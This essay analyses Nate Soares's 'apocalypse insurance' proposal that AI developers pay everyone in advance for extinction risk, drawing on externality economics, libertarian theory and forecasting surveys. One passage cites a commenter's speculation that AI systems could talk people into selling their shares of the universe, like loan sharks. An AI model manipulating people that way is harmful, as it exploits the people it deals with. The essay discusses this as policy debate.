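# Nate Soares's "Apocalypse Insurance" Proposal for AI Developers

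## What Soares proposed: paying people before their lives are put at risk

Apocalypse insurance is Nate Soares's name for a payment that an AI developer would make now to compensate each person it puts at risk of death. The risk he has in mind is that an AI system kills everyone. He proposed the idea on 28 November 2023 in a short post titled *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, which he published under the username So8res on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI. He opens by saying that he does not expect anyone on Earth to adopt the policy, but he thought the correct answer was worth stating anyway.

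Soares had worked on the subject for almost a decade by then. He left an engineering job at Google in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. MIRI announced in 2023 that he had moved from executive director to president, a post he still holds. He and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports him saying that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

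Soares therefore wants AI development to stop, and he advocates a worldwide shutdown that states would enforce, as a last resort. His post argues that a libertarian can object to what AI companies are doing without making an exception for markets he finds frightening. The objection might seem inconsistent with libertarianism, which holds that people may do as they like with what is theirs so long as they leave other people and their property alone.

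### From a punch to an uncovered risk

Soares starts from the saying that a person's right to swing a fist ends where someone else's nose begins. A libertarian can object to being punched without making an exception to their principles, because the freedom to swing a fist never included hitting someone. The objection doesn't require a large state either, and Soares mentions private security and private arbitration as ways a staunch libertarian might enforce this limit.

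The case is messier if the neighbour sets up a factory that emits lead dust and threatens a child's health. The neighbour has some right to run a factory. The family next door could hire mercenaries to close it, and then more to defeat those the owner hires in response, but nobody wants to live like that. Soares writes that a common libertarian answer is to charge the owner for the damage.

Economists call this kind of damage an externality: a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders without compensating them. Pollution is the textbook case. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a polluter considers only its own costs and profits, so it produces more than it would if it also had to count the costs to its neighbours. Suppose the factory makes a profit of $1 million a year and the dust does $3 million of harm. The owner will carry on if the harm is free, but an owner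 who must pay for it will spend $500,000 on filters that contain the dust, or look for another metal. If neither works, the owner will close the factory, because the harm exceeds the profit. Soares likewise relies on greed to change behaviour once the bill arrives. He grants that many costs are not worth billing for, given the bureaucracy and the chilling effect.

However, if someone does more damage than they can pay for, the victims bear the rest. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. ("Judgment proof" describes a party who cannot pay in full what a court awards against it.) A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant,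 where an accident could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

Limited liability widens the gap, because it means a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, whatever damage the company does. A shareholder in the utility who has a fortune elsewhere would keep it after a meltdown. Soares calls the rule "a risk subsidy", and some lawyers dislike it too. *Against Limited Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) calls it a necessary evil that is no longer necessary, and proposes a federal statute that would make a company's controllers liable instead. This reform would change little in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect, even from a founder with a hundred billion dollars.

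### How a pool covers a loss that no member could

The standard remedy for damage that one person can't pay for is liability insurance, which pays the people the policyholder harms. Soares gives the example of a hundred people who each have a 1% risk of causing damage ten times greater than they can pay for. They agree in advance to pool their money to cover the damage that an unlucky few cause.

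If each person's wealth is W, an accident does 10W of damage. Each of the hundred members has a 1% chance of causing one, so the expected damage per member is 0.01 × 10W, or a tenth of W. If every member pays in that amount, the fund holds 10W, which covers one accident. There is about a 37% chance of no accident, about a 37% chance of exactly one, and about a 26% chance of two or more, in which case the fund runs short and some victims go uncompensated. Soares qualified his figure with "roughly". Contributions of a fifth of W would cut the chance of a shortfall to about 8%.

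A larger pool works even better. With ten thousand members, the number of accidents will usually be close to a hundred, and if each member pays in 12% of their wealth, the fund will fall short only about 2% of the time. Pooling risk this way depends on accidents happening independently and on most members (and their money) surviving any one of them.

Soares has the hundred people simply agree to pool, but Shavell's analysis implies that many of them would refuse, a problem Soares does not address. Without insurance, a member has a 99% chance of keeping W and a 1% chance of losing it, for an average of 0.99W. With full cover at a fair price, the member has 0.9W for certain. Nine-tenths of the premium covers damage that the member could never have paid for. A person who cares only about the average outcome would therefore stay out, and Shavell proves that even people who dislike risk will buy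 no cover if their assets are small enough compared with the harm they might do. The victims need the pool much more than its members do, so people have to be required or given an incentive to join.

Soares argues that when people take massive risks, keep the gains if things go well and leave others with the losses if they don't, that is "just theft with extra steps". He says a society should use the same means against anyone who imposes risks they have neither the money nor the insurance to cover as it uses against thieves. He concedes that this is fundamentally harder than catching thieves, because theft is easier to detect and risk is hard to analyse.

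Soares holds that the people exposed to a risk lose something as soon as the gamble begins, because they have been made to back somebody else's bet without a share in the winnings. Much depends on this claim, because a risk may never harm anyone, unlike lead dust, whose harm a doctor can find in a child's blood. On one ordinary view, a company whose gamble succeeds has injured no one.

### When the loss kills the insurer too

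*Secondary Risk Markets*, a later LessWrong post whose comments discuss Soares's idea, lists several reasons why driving is unusually easy to insure. Insurers compete, which holds prices down. Accidents are common enough that an insurer who misprices policies soon loses money and corrects the prices, and small enough that the mistake does not bankrupt the firm. Drivers are numerous and fairly predictable, so simple pricing formulas are enough. Rare and enormous losses have none of these features. A commenter on Soares's post, who claimed professional knowledge of law and insurance, pointed out that insurers systematically exclude war damage and nuclear accidents from their contracts.

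Extinction is a worse case than either. In the pool of a hundred, one ordinary accident leaves ninety-nine solvent members, a fund, and victims who can be compensated. If the accident kills everyone, the fund, its contributors, and the people it was meant to compensate are all gone, so larger contributions do not help. Adding members increases the risk. If each of a hundred independently has a 1% chance of ending the world, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

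When Soares described the idea in person, people regularly objected that insurance pays only after the event, so there is no point in making Alice hold a policy that pays out if she destroys the world. They said any insurer would sell her one very cheaply, knowing that it would never have to pay. The objection is right about ordinary insurance. For $1 trillion of cover against a disaster with a 5% chance of happening, an insurer that expected to survive the disaster would have to charge $50 billion just to break even. An insurer that expected to be destroyed in it would expect to pay nothing, so competition would push the premium down towards the cost of the paperwork, and the premium would stay there even if the chance of disaster rose to 50%. Under a law that required this sort of cover, reckless developers would therefore pay the same as careful ones.

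Under Soares's proposal, apocalypse insurance has to pay out before any destruction, directly to each person the developer endangers. He compares this to aeroplanes, which have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses they fly over. A strict libertarian could say that residents should charge for that risk, in a very small amount proportional to it. The payments would compensate the residents and give aeroplane builders a reason to make safer planes.

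Soares describes this as a trade that can benefit both sides. Each person has a minimum payment they would accept to live with the risk. If these payments add up to less than the developer expects to make, it can pay everyone and still come out ahead. If they add up to more, it cannot afford the risk and has to reduce it or stop. Soares thinks AI developers are in the second position because the risk is not small and falls on everybody, so his proposal about payments becomes an argument for stopping.

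Paying early creates two difficulties. The first is that once a developer has paid, carelessness costs it nothing extra unless the next payment goes up. Soares's summary at the top of the post says that premiums should depend on developers' behaviour, but somebody would have to be able to see that behaviour. Shavell found that ordinary liability insurance leads people to take proper care when insurers can tie premiums to precautions, but makes them less careful when insurers cannot, as when an insurer does not know how well a utility trains its reactor operators. A commenter under *Secondary Risk Markets* asks how premiums in Soares's scheme would depend on behaviour, and whether a regulator would just set that relationship. Near the end of the post, Soares says premiums would be proportional to a developer's risk of destroying the world, multiplied by the size of the cosmic endowment (all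 the resources in the universe that a surviving civilisation could one day use), but he does not settle who would assess that risk.

The other difficulty is learning how large the risk is. Soares suggests that a sane society might notice it through large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events. But people who bet on extinction never get paid, as also discussed under *Secondary Risk Markets*, so nobody has a financial reason to raise the market's estimate to the right level. Soares noticed that extinction insurance is worthless for the same reason, but he seems to have missed that the problem also applies to prediction markets.

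### Insurance, consent or a charge

"If it pays out in advance it isn't insurance," wrote a commenter on Soares's post. The commenter is right about the word. Insurance collects money from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss, after they suffer it. Under Soares's proposal, everyone at risk would receive money before losing anything, and nobody would pool money. Another commenter wondered whether Soares meant that developers should pay premiums, not payouts. The payment resembles a premium because its size depends on the risk, and a payout because it goes to the potential victims. A former accountant agreed with the aim but also thought insurance was the wrong term. This commenter wanted AI companies to report an estimated liability for catastrophe in their audited accounts, with the proceeds going into a pool for averting the danger.

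If apocalypse insurance isn't insurance, the post can be read as proposing either of the two classic remedies for externalities that Helbling describes. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by an amount equal to the harm they do. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that polluters and their neighbours could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. Under Pigou's approach, someone would put a monetary value on the danger to each person, and the developer would pay that amount whether or not the person agreed. Under Coase's, the developer would have to buy each person's consent, and anyone could name a price or refuse to sell.

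Soares describes the payment both as a charge and as a purchase of consent. The aeroplane bill, "proportional to the risk", is a charge. But in a footnote he says his neighbours are welcome to punch him if they pay his "cheerful price", meaning a price at which he would be glad of the bargain, and that payment buys his consent. The difference matters for his argument about theft. Someone who takes a car without asking has stolen it, even if he leaves its market value in an envelope. If uncovered risk is theft in the ordinary sense, fair compensation is not enough and the developer needs permission, which is very hard to get. Helbling notes that bargaining can only work where property rights are clear, transaction costs are low, and neither uncertainty nor one-sided knowledge gets in the way. A deal between an AI company and all of humanity, over a danger whose size nobody agrees on, meets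 none of the practical conditions, and one person could block it by refusing every offer. The charge looks more feasible, but the theft argument supports it less well.

Soares's caveats leave open how to assess the risk, whether a company could pay with a share of what its AI later earns, and whether people not yet born have a claim. He adds that Earth probably lacks the logistical capacity for anything like this. When a commenter complained that the proposal "seems underspecified", Soares agreed and replied that he had been defending two theoretical points. He had included the caveats to make clear that he was not proposing a policy, but apparently they had failed to do so. The first point is that risking what belongs to others, without the means to cover the risk, is an indirect and probabilistic form of theft, which the institutions that support markets must address. The second is that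 if the risk is that everyone dies, the premiums must go to individuals in advance, since actuaries could not pay them a large sum later. He concludes from these points that a society that lets AI development continue at current levels of knowledge is doing something very wrong, even by laissez-faire standards.

This is a fair reply to the complaint, because a debt can be owed even if nobody knows how to calculate or collect it. But the conclusion needs more than the two points. A developer whose work had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone would also be imposing a risk it could not cover, yet it would owe each person only a trifling sum and could then carry on. The principle becomes a case against the AI companies only with Soares's further belief that their risk is large, which he mostly asserts rather than argues for in the post.

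## Whether libertarian principles support the charge, and who would enforce it

Soares says that billing AI developers for the danger they create fits libertarianism "without any asterisks", but that depends on the kind of libertarianism. Many libertarians base their politics on the non-aggression principle, which permits force only against people who start or threaten force. A developer that refuses to pay has not hit anyone or taken anything. To justify collecting the money by force, a libertarian would have to show that creating the risk is itself aggression. A commenter on Soares's post argued that prominent libertarians would deny this. Their writings mostly support the commenter, though one contains a passage that supports Soares.

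### When a risk counts as aggression

Murray Rothbard, the leading economist among free-market anarchists, set a strict test for using force in self-defence in chapter 12 of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), online as the Mises Institute's *The Right to Self-Defense*. He allows force against a robber who pulls a gun, since the threat is equivalent to the attack. But the threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and expressed in an overt act. Rothbard worried that a looser test would let people justify too much. Supporters of Prohibition argued that drinking made crime more likely, so a ban was a kind of self-defence. By the same reasoning, he says, a government could make everyone take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them are irritable and commit more crimes. He puts the burden of proof on whoever uses force, and gives the accused the benefit of any doubt.

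Training an AI model is an overt act, but the deaths it might cause are several uncertain steps away. Soares could reply that waiting for an immediate threat makes no sense if the threat becomes immediate only when nobody can stop it. That seems right, but it is a reason to qualify Rothbard's requirement that a threat be immediate, not a way to meet it.

Walter Block, who works in Rothbard's tradition, discussed cases closer to AI. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) argue that whether a person may own a weapon depends on whether the owner can confine the damage to attackers. This test allows a pistol but not a hydrogen bomb in a city basement, even if its owner only wants to contemplate it as art. They consider a nuclear power station lawful, although it could also kill bystanders, because it isn't a weapon. They take the same view of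 aircraft and of laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses. They add that a rule against everything whose worst case can't be contained would also close roofless baseball stadiums, since a home run can break a window.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Soares, who used aeroplanes as his example of a risk that a strict libertarian could bill for, because Block and Block discuss what people may prohibit, not what they may charge for. In a footnote they endorse strict liability, a duty to pay for harm however careful one was, so an airline would presumably owe damages if its plane fell on a house. Allowing an activity and making someone pay for any harm afterwards is a reasonable way to treat accidents, but it can't work if the accident leaves nobody alive to pay or receive damages.

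The commenter left out a passage that helps Soares, in which Block and Block say that a doomsday device able to blow up the Earth and everyone on it is offensive in itself, and that people may properly prohibit it. They would still ask whether an AI system is a weapon, and a company that builds one to write software would say no. But they have no precise rule for borderline cases, such as a bomb whose trigger is a mile from the rest of it, and they leave these to context and the opinion of the "reasonable man". If reasonable people came to regard superintelligent AI as a doomsday device, Block and Block would have grounds for a ban. Other libertarians would object even then. In *Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2021) dispute that merely possessing a nuclear weapon is aggression, and deny that bystanders can settle the matter by saying they feel threatened.

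The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks risk is one of the reasons to abandon the non-aggression principle. In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, Zwolinski (2013) imagines someone who puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. He then asks what changes with five bullets. Most people judge a risk by how large and likely the harm is, how much the activity matters and how burdensome a safer alternative would be. Zwolinski argues that an absolute ban on aggression can't take any of this into account, so either no risk is aggression until it does harm, or every risk is, including driving to work. AI developers would then either owe nothing until it is too late to pay, or count as aggressors along with everyone else.

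George H. Smith, a libertarian writer, answered that any reasonable person would recognise the revolver as a threat, and that accidents are different. In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, he says that people who dislike the risk of driving can stay off the road, and people who fear falling aeroplanes can "move to a safer location". The commenter quoted this advice as evidence against Soares. Smith would probably class an AI catastrophe as an accident, because the developers aren't aiming at anyone. But he tolerates accidents because people can keep out of their way, and nobody can escape extinction by moving.

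Another reply to Zwolinski, published by the Mises Institute, is that a society's conventions can settle which risks count, so the principle need not forbid every risk or allow them all. This is probably Soares's best option if he wants to keep the principle, since a society could adopt a convention against risking everyone's lives. The charge would then follow from the principle only where people already accept something like his view of AI. Zwolinski later offered a more moderate version of the principle in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016), but he holds that a full defence of libertarianism needs more than non-aggression.

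### Nozick on paying everyone exposed

The closest thing to apocalypse insurance in libertarian theory is in chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), published about fifty years before Soares's post. Nozick describes each person as having a boundary that others may not cross without consent, and asks when someone may cross it anyway if they compensate that person. He admits that risk is a serious problem for anyone who believes in natural rights. If stealing a penny violates a person's rights, it is hard to find a principled point at which a small chance of a great harm becomes acceptable, and Nozick doesn't find one.

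Nozick considers three policies for a risky act. A society could ban it and punish offenders even if nobody gets hurt. It could allow the act if the person responsible pays those who do get hurt. Or it could require payment to everyone exposed, whether or not the harm happens, which is what Soares proposes. Nozick thinks this third policy is fairer than Charles Fried's scheme, in which people grant each other the right to impose normal risks of death. (Fried's scheme would suit AI badly because the public imposes no comparable risk on developers.) But he expects that measuring every risk and making every payment would cost an enormous amount, and says that paying only the actual victims would be far more manageable.

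Death is the hard case, because the victim cannot collect. Nozick suggests that everyone who runs the risk might be paid instead, but he also describes an arrangement that would make this unnecessary. Suppose a factory must pay $1 million to the estate of anyone it kills, and each neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. A neighbour could sell the right to that payment, for at most $1,000, to a company that buys many such claims. The neighbour has money to spend while alive, and the factory pays only for actual deaths. If the danger is extinction, though, the claim is worthless because the company would not survive to collect on it, which leaves only direct payment in advance. Soares's post doesn't mention Nozick, but this argument strongly supports Soares's view that developers should pay in advance.

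Nozick also explains why payment might not be enough. If a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. People he threatens but never injures will be afraid too, and they receive no compensation. Nozick concludes that a society may ban some acts even when the victims would be fully compensated. He also thinks bare compensation divides the gains unfairly. If a developer would pay up to $5,000 to expose you to a risk and you would accept $1,000, a charge of $1,000 gives the developer the entire $4,000 gain. Negotiation is the reliable way to find the right price. These arguments favour buying consent over imposing a charge, and they favour an outright ban where fear is widespread.

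Soares calls uncovered risk theft, but Nozick is much less sure that it is a wrong in itself. Nozick argues that so many ordinary acts endanger others that a society which banned all the uninsured ones would hardly count as free. Yet he also asks why some people should bear the burden of others' freedom. He gives the example of a person with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If that person were banned from driving, they would have to pay for taxis so that others could feel safer. Nozick concludes that the others may impose the ban but must make up for the disadvantage it causes, a rule he calls the principle of compensation.

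Nozick requires compensation only for people whom a ban leaves disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, so the public may not have to compensate AI companies for stopping them. In his view, you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and residents owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using a profitable but very dangerous process, provided the manufacturer has other ways to earn a living. An AI developer barred from training a more powerful model but allowed to sell its existing ones is in much the same position. Nozick also denies that people must bargain with whoever endangers them, and observes that a protection racket's customers get only what they would have had if the racketeers had left them alone.

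Nozick therefore leaves room both for the charge and for a ban, which is more than Rothbard does. He doesn't specify how large a risk must be before either becomes legitimate, and he says he is not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he has not worked out.

### Who decides what the risk is

A libertarian who accepts all this still has to trust someone to measure the danger. One commenter took the hard line partly out of concern that government power tends to expand. Libertarians of this kind want courts to enforce only a short, clear list of harms. Soares's charge would penalise developers for predicted harm, and whoever makes the prediction could use the same discretion against other activities that ought to flourish in a free society. The commenter thought some version might work if people could measure expected harm by a transparent and widely accepted method, but considered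 this a long way off.

Another commenter argued from self-defence. If your neighbour Bob lines the edge of his property with dynamite, you don't have to wait until he lights the fuse. The commenter thought you could also stop Bob from building a homemade nuclear reactor, even if he meant no harm and trusted his precautions far more than you did, provided a reasonable person would be confident that serious harm was likely. A group with a good record of approving safe projects and condemning bad ones could make this workable, because a reasonable person would consult it before interfering. This still relies on discretion, though it is an improvement to give that discretion to people who have earned trust. The commenter also conceded that there was far less agreement about AI than about reactors, and that for the moment persuasion was the only real way forward.

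A harsher objection was that anyone who wants to restrict a libertarian's freedom can invent an externality and demand payment for it. The examples ranged from climate change to God sending a hurricane to punish homosexuality. One reply was that a litterer who admits the litter hurts wildlife but won't pay to have it removed is refusing to pay for a real harm, while someone who denies that God sends hurricanes is disputing whether the harm exists, which courts would have to decide.

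The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't support Soares's argument about AI. Developers who reject his estimate are disputing cause and effect, rather than admitting the damage and refusing to pay, so they would be entitled to a hearing, and Soares would have to win it. He cites a figure that 93% of people working on the problem see at least a 10% chance that AI destroys much of the future's value. A court might reasonably answer that people tend to choose that work because they already think the danger is serious.

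Another commenter feared that AI could ruin humanity without breaking any libertarian rule. AI systems might gradually become better than people at everything, take all the jobs and outbid everyone for resources. Libertarians generally hold that people who lose out in fair competition have no claim against the winners. Someone replied that the problem goes away if every living person receives a random, tradable share of the universe now. The first commenter expected AI systems to talk people into selling their shares, like loan sharks dealing with customers who don't understand money. The reply was that a liberal society could, in principle, treat overwhelming persuasion as a kind of theft.

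Giving people ownership of the universe would also be odd for a libertarian. According to Block and Block, people come to own unowned things by homesteading them, and no one has homesteaded another galaxy. This objection doesn't undermine the charge for risking death, but it shows how little that charge covers, since a developer whose AI was certain to leave everyone alive but destitute would owe nothing for apocalypse insurance.

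### A boycott, or a state by another name

Soares would like a world in which developers pay or shut down under a basic agreement among people who trade with each other. Anyone who broke the agreement would face no violence, but "civilized people" would refuse to do business with them. A commenter asked who would jail researchers who built AI without paying, and why that enforcer would not be a state.

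If the only penalty is a refusal to trade, the arrangement satisfies even Rothbard. He says that people may organise a boycott for trivial or immoral reasons, because nobody has a right to their custom. A chipmaker could therefore refuse to supply a developer without first proving that the developer's work was aggression. But a boycott works only if nearly everyone the developer could trade with joins it. A developer could carry on with one chip supplier, one source of electricity and enough customers, all of whom could profit from ignoring the agreement. The organisers could boycott them too, but if that failed they would have to give up or use force.

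Using force would make the commenter right. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, defines a state as an organisation that claims, and in practice holds, the sole right to the most important uses of force across a large territory. He recounts a dilemma that the anarchist Roy Childs put to the novelist Ayn Rand in 1969: her minimal government would initiate force if it shut down a competing service, but would no longer be a government if it let the competitor operate.

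Nozick tried to resolve the dilemma with his theory of risk. He argued that a private protection agency could acquire the powers of a state without violating anyone's rights, by banning dangerous ways of enforcing justice and compensating the people this disadvantaged. Reason's reviewer of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* saw that the same theory would apply to a machine that probably won't blow up but could destroy the whole neighbourhood if it did. Warren thinks Nozick's argument fails at every step. A libertarian who agrees with Warren can join Soares's boycott but not a body that uses force to impose it.

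Soares doesn't claim that the boycott would work in the real world. He spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect governments to solve the problem. By 2023 he thought that this research had not worked out and that the field as a whole had made little progress, so he turned to governments. He writes that the world has no way to organize a voluntary agreement on this scale, but it does have states, and alliances between states have worked before, as with nuclear weapons. He therefore advocates a global shutdown of AI development until people understand what they are doing or have enhanced human abilities enough to do it properly. He says this is neither his ideal nor something he expects to succeed.

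One libertarian commenter agreed that developers should stop but did not want a democratic government to decide it. The commenter argued that choosing a good government is itself a public good, since each voter must make the effort to learn which policies work but shares the benefit with everyone else. That is a fair reason to doubt governments, but a worldwide boycott would face the same problem and have no power to tax or compel anyone.

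Soares's later work is almost entirely about the shutdown. In their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky call for an international ban on building superintelligence, with powerful AI chips kept where inspectors can monitor them. They suggest limiting anyone outside the monitoring system to as few as eight of the best 2024 chips, and say governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and restrict dangerous research.

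Soares's chip limit departs far from the non-aggression principle. Under Rothbard's test, a person who keeps nine such chips in a garage has threatened nobody, and an inspector who seized them would be the aggressor. Nozick could permit the seizure if the danger were great enough. But if the chips were the owner's only means of earning an ordinary living, Nozick would expect the people made safer to pay for the loss.

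## What the payment would cost

Soares gives no figure for the premium. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he multiplies the risk of destroying the world by the size of the cosmic endowment, which makes the premium enormous at almost any probability. If the endowment were worth a trillion times the world's present annual output of roughly $100 trillion, a developer with a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world would owe $100 trillion.

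Elsewhere in the post he describes the payment as a trade with each person whose life the developer risks. That suggests a much lower price, because it covers only living people. At the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use, a one-in-a-trillion risk would cost a thousandth of a cent per person. One commenter, who read the proposal this way, thought it was already unworkable and that counting future people would make it worse. Unborn people can't receive money or agree to a trade, so it isn't clear who would collect the part of the premium above what living people would accept.

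### Pricing the lives of people alive now

The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people accept to take small risks of death. If ten thousand workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing them, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. The fair payment for a small risk is then the probability of death multiplied by $10 million.

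One commenter cited a forecast that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse by 2100. At that probability, a developer would owe each American $38,000, or about $13 trillion for all 340 million. At 10%, it would owe each American $1 million, or $340 trillion in total, which is more than three years of world economic output.

But the formula holds only for small risks. Applied to larger ones, it implies that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million. People ask for more per unit of risk as the risk grows, because extra money helps them less once they have plenty, and they can't use it if they die.

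In a simple model, a person has $1 million and a wellbeing of w/(w + 1/9), where w is their wealth in millions of dollars, and death counts as zero. Their wellbeing is now 0.9, and no amount of money can raise it above 1. If they face a probability p of dying, they will accept a payment only if (1 − p) times their wellbeing after the payment is at least 0.9. For tiny risks, their price matches the $10 million formula, but it soon rises above the formula as the risk grows.

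| Chance of death | Payment by the formula | Total for the United States by the formula | Payment the imagined person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $38,000 | $13 trillion | $39,500 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $170 trillion | $1 million |
| 9% | $900,000 | $306 trillion | $9 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | No sum is enough |

At a 10% risk, even unlimited wealth would give this person only a 90% chance of a wellbeing of 1, which is no better than what they have. Real people might reach this limit at a much higher or lower risk, but anyone whose wellbeing money can raise only so far has one. Below that limit, the formula tends to underestimate the payment they would need.

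### People with no price

A commenter on Soares's post said they would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if they already had $50 million. These choices are consistent if $50 million buys more than 84% of the wellbeing that money could ever provide. The commenter added that as extinction becomes more likely and closer, there may be no payment that people should rationally accept, since someone who may die next year has little time to spend the money.

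Since the developer has to compensate everyone at once, the commenter concluded that a single rich person could make the developer uninsurable. That person would refuse sincerely, because no payment would make up for their loss. Others could refuse just to get a higher price. Once a developer has bought everyone else's consent, the last seller can demand nearly all of the developer's expected profit, so everyone has a reason to try to be last.

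A compulsory charge removes the veto, but it doesn't fully compensate the rich person who refuses. At high risks, it would also leave many people uncompensated while the developer went ahead. Soares's claim that each person presumably has a price therefore seems right for aeroplanes but doubtful for the risks he attributes to AI.

Another commenter wondered whether people would take a 16% risk of death within ten years for a better chance of living more than a thousand healthy years. A person who is already rich may value longer life more than money, but how much they value it depends on how much they care about the distant future. Someone who expects to live another 60 years and values each year 5% less than the one before should accept no more than about a 5% chance of immediate death in exchange for 5,000 years. At that discount rate, 5,000 years are worth about 20 times as much as the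 coming year, and the 60 years they already expect are worth about 19 times as much. A person who didn't discount at all would accept almost a 99% chance of death for the same 5,000 years.

### Paying with a share of the future

The commenter who cited the 0.38% forecast calculated a much smaller payment by valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion. A 0.38% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year if split into 77 equal yearly instalments up to 2100. The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. The $2,000 trillion works out to about $250,000 for each of the world's eight billion people, a fortieth of the US figure.

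The commenter felt that even this bill was close to cheating, like Pascal's wager, where a tiny chance of an enormous stake outweighs everything else. Anyone whose actions had more than a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. The commenter conceded that this might be fair, and that they might have poor intuitions about how large such a chance is.

With instalments, people would not receive all the money in advance. If everyone died in 2040, they would have received only 17 of the 77 payments. The schedule would work if the danger were the same every year, because each instalment would cover that year's risk. But if most of the danger comes when developers first build superintelligent systems, people need to receive most of the money before then.

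No company has trillions of dollars to hand out, so Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of what their AI later earns. But he adds that a developer doing the job properly would not impose its own wishes on the future, and that the cosmic endowment is "not quite theirs to give", so perhaps the developer should borrow only against its own share.

The commenter thought this loophole made the plan almost worthless. Suppose OpenAI announces that if it creates superintelligence, it will keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the other 90%. When its payment comes due, it offers humanity 91% instead. One per cent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so on paper OpenAI has overpaid. But it has only changed a hypothetical promise, and it threatens the world as much as before. As with ordinary insurance, humanity would also receive nothing if the AI killed everyone.

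Soares had anticipated part of this problem. In his caveats, he distinguishes all the value a developer's AI might create from the small part that exists only because of that developer, since a slightly safer group might offer the same gains a little later. Suppose one developer could deliver a good future now with a 10% risk of extinction, and another could deliver the same future in five years with a 5% risk. If that future would last a million years, the first developer adds five years, or one part in 200,000 of its value. It also adds five percentage points of extinction risk, an expected loss of one part in 20 of that value. The expected harm is about 10,000 times the expected good, so the developer has no net gain to borrow against.

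This is a strong answer if a safer developer is coming. It is weaker for people who are old or ill now and might not survive the five-year wait. A company can also always argue that its rivals are more reckless. Somebody would have to estimate what the rest of the industry would have done, which may be harder than estimating the risk.

The same commenter also had the opposite worry, that without loans against the future, an unaffordable premium might block a project that was 99% likely to bring about a permanent utopia and only 0.38% likely to end the world. Most people would probably want that project to go ahead if they believed the numbers. Under the consent version of Soares's scheme, they could agree to it without being paid, or even pay the developer to continue, but the developer would still owe trillions if the scheme imposed a fixed charge for the danger. Avoiding this would require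 subtracting expected benefits from the charge, which would give the developer a strong reason to exaggerate them.

### Where the probabilities come from

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants included experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but few changed their minds. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Using the experts' figure would raise the payment from $38,000 to $300,000 per American.

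The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But forecasting stopped a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the superforecasters underestimated the AI progress that followed. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four mathematics and language tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. This is only a modest reason to suspect that 0.38% is too low, because the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

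A follow-up project had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. If these were estimates of extinction alone, the formula would set the payment at $2 million per person using the concerned group's figure and $12,000 using the sceptics'.

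Newer estimates are mostly higher than 0.38%, though they often cover more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so the bill would be more than three times as high if an assessor used the mean instead of the median.

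The institute polled another panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, the chance is 2%. Most people could survive such a disaster, so the price per person would be lower than for a 10% chance of extinction. If exactly a tenth of people died, each person's risk would be 1% and the formula would give $100,000.

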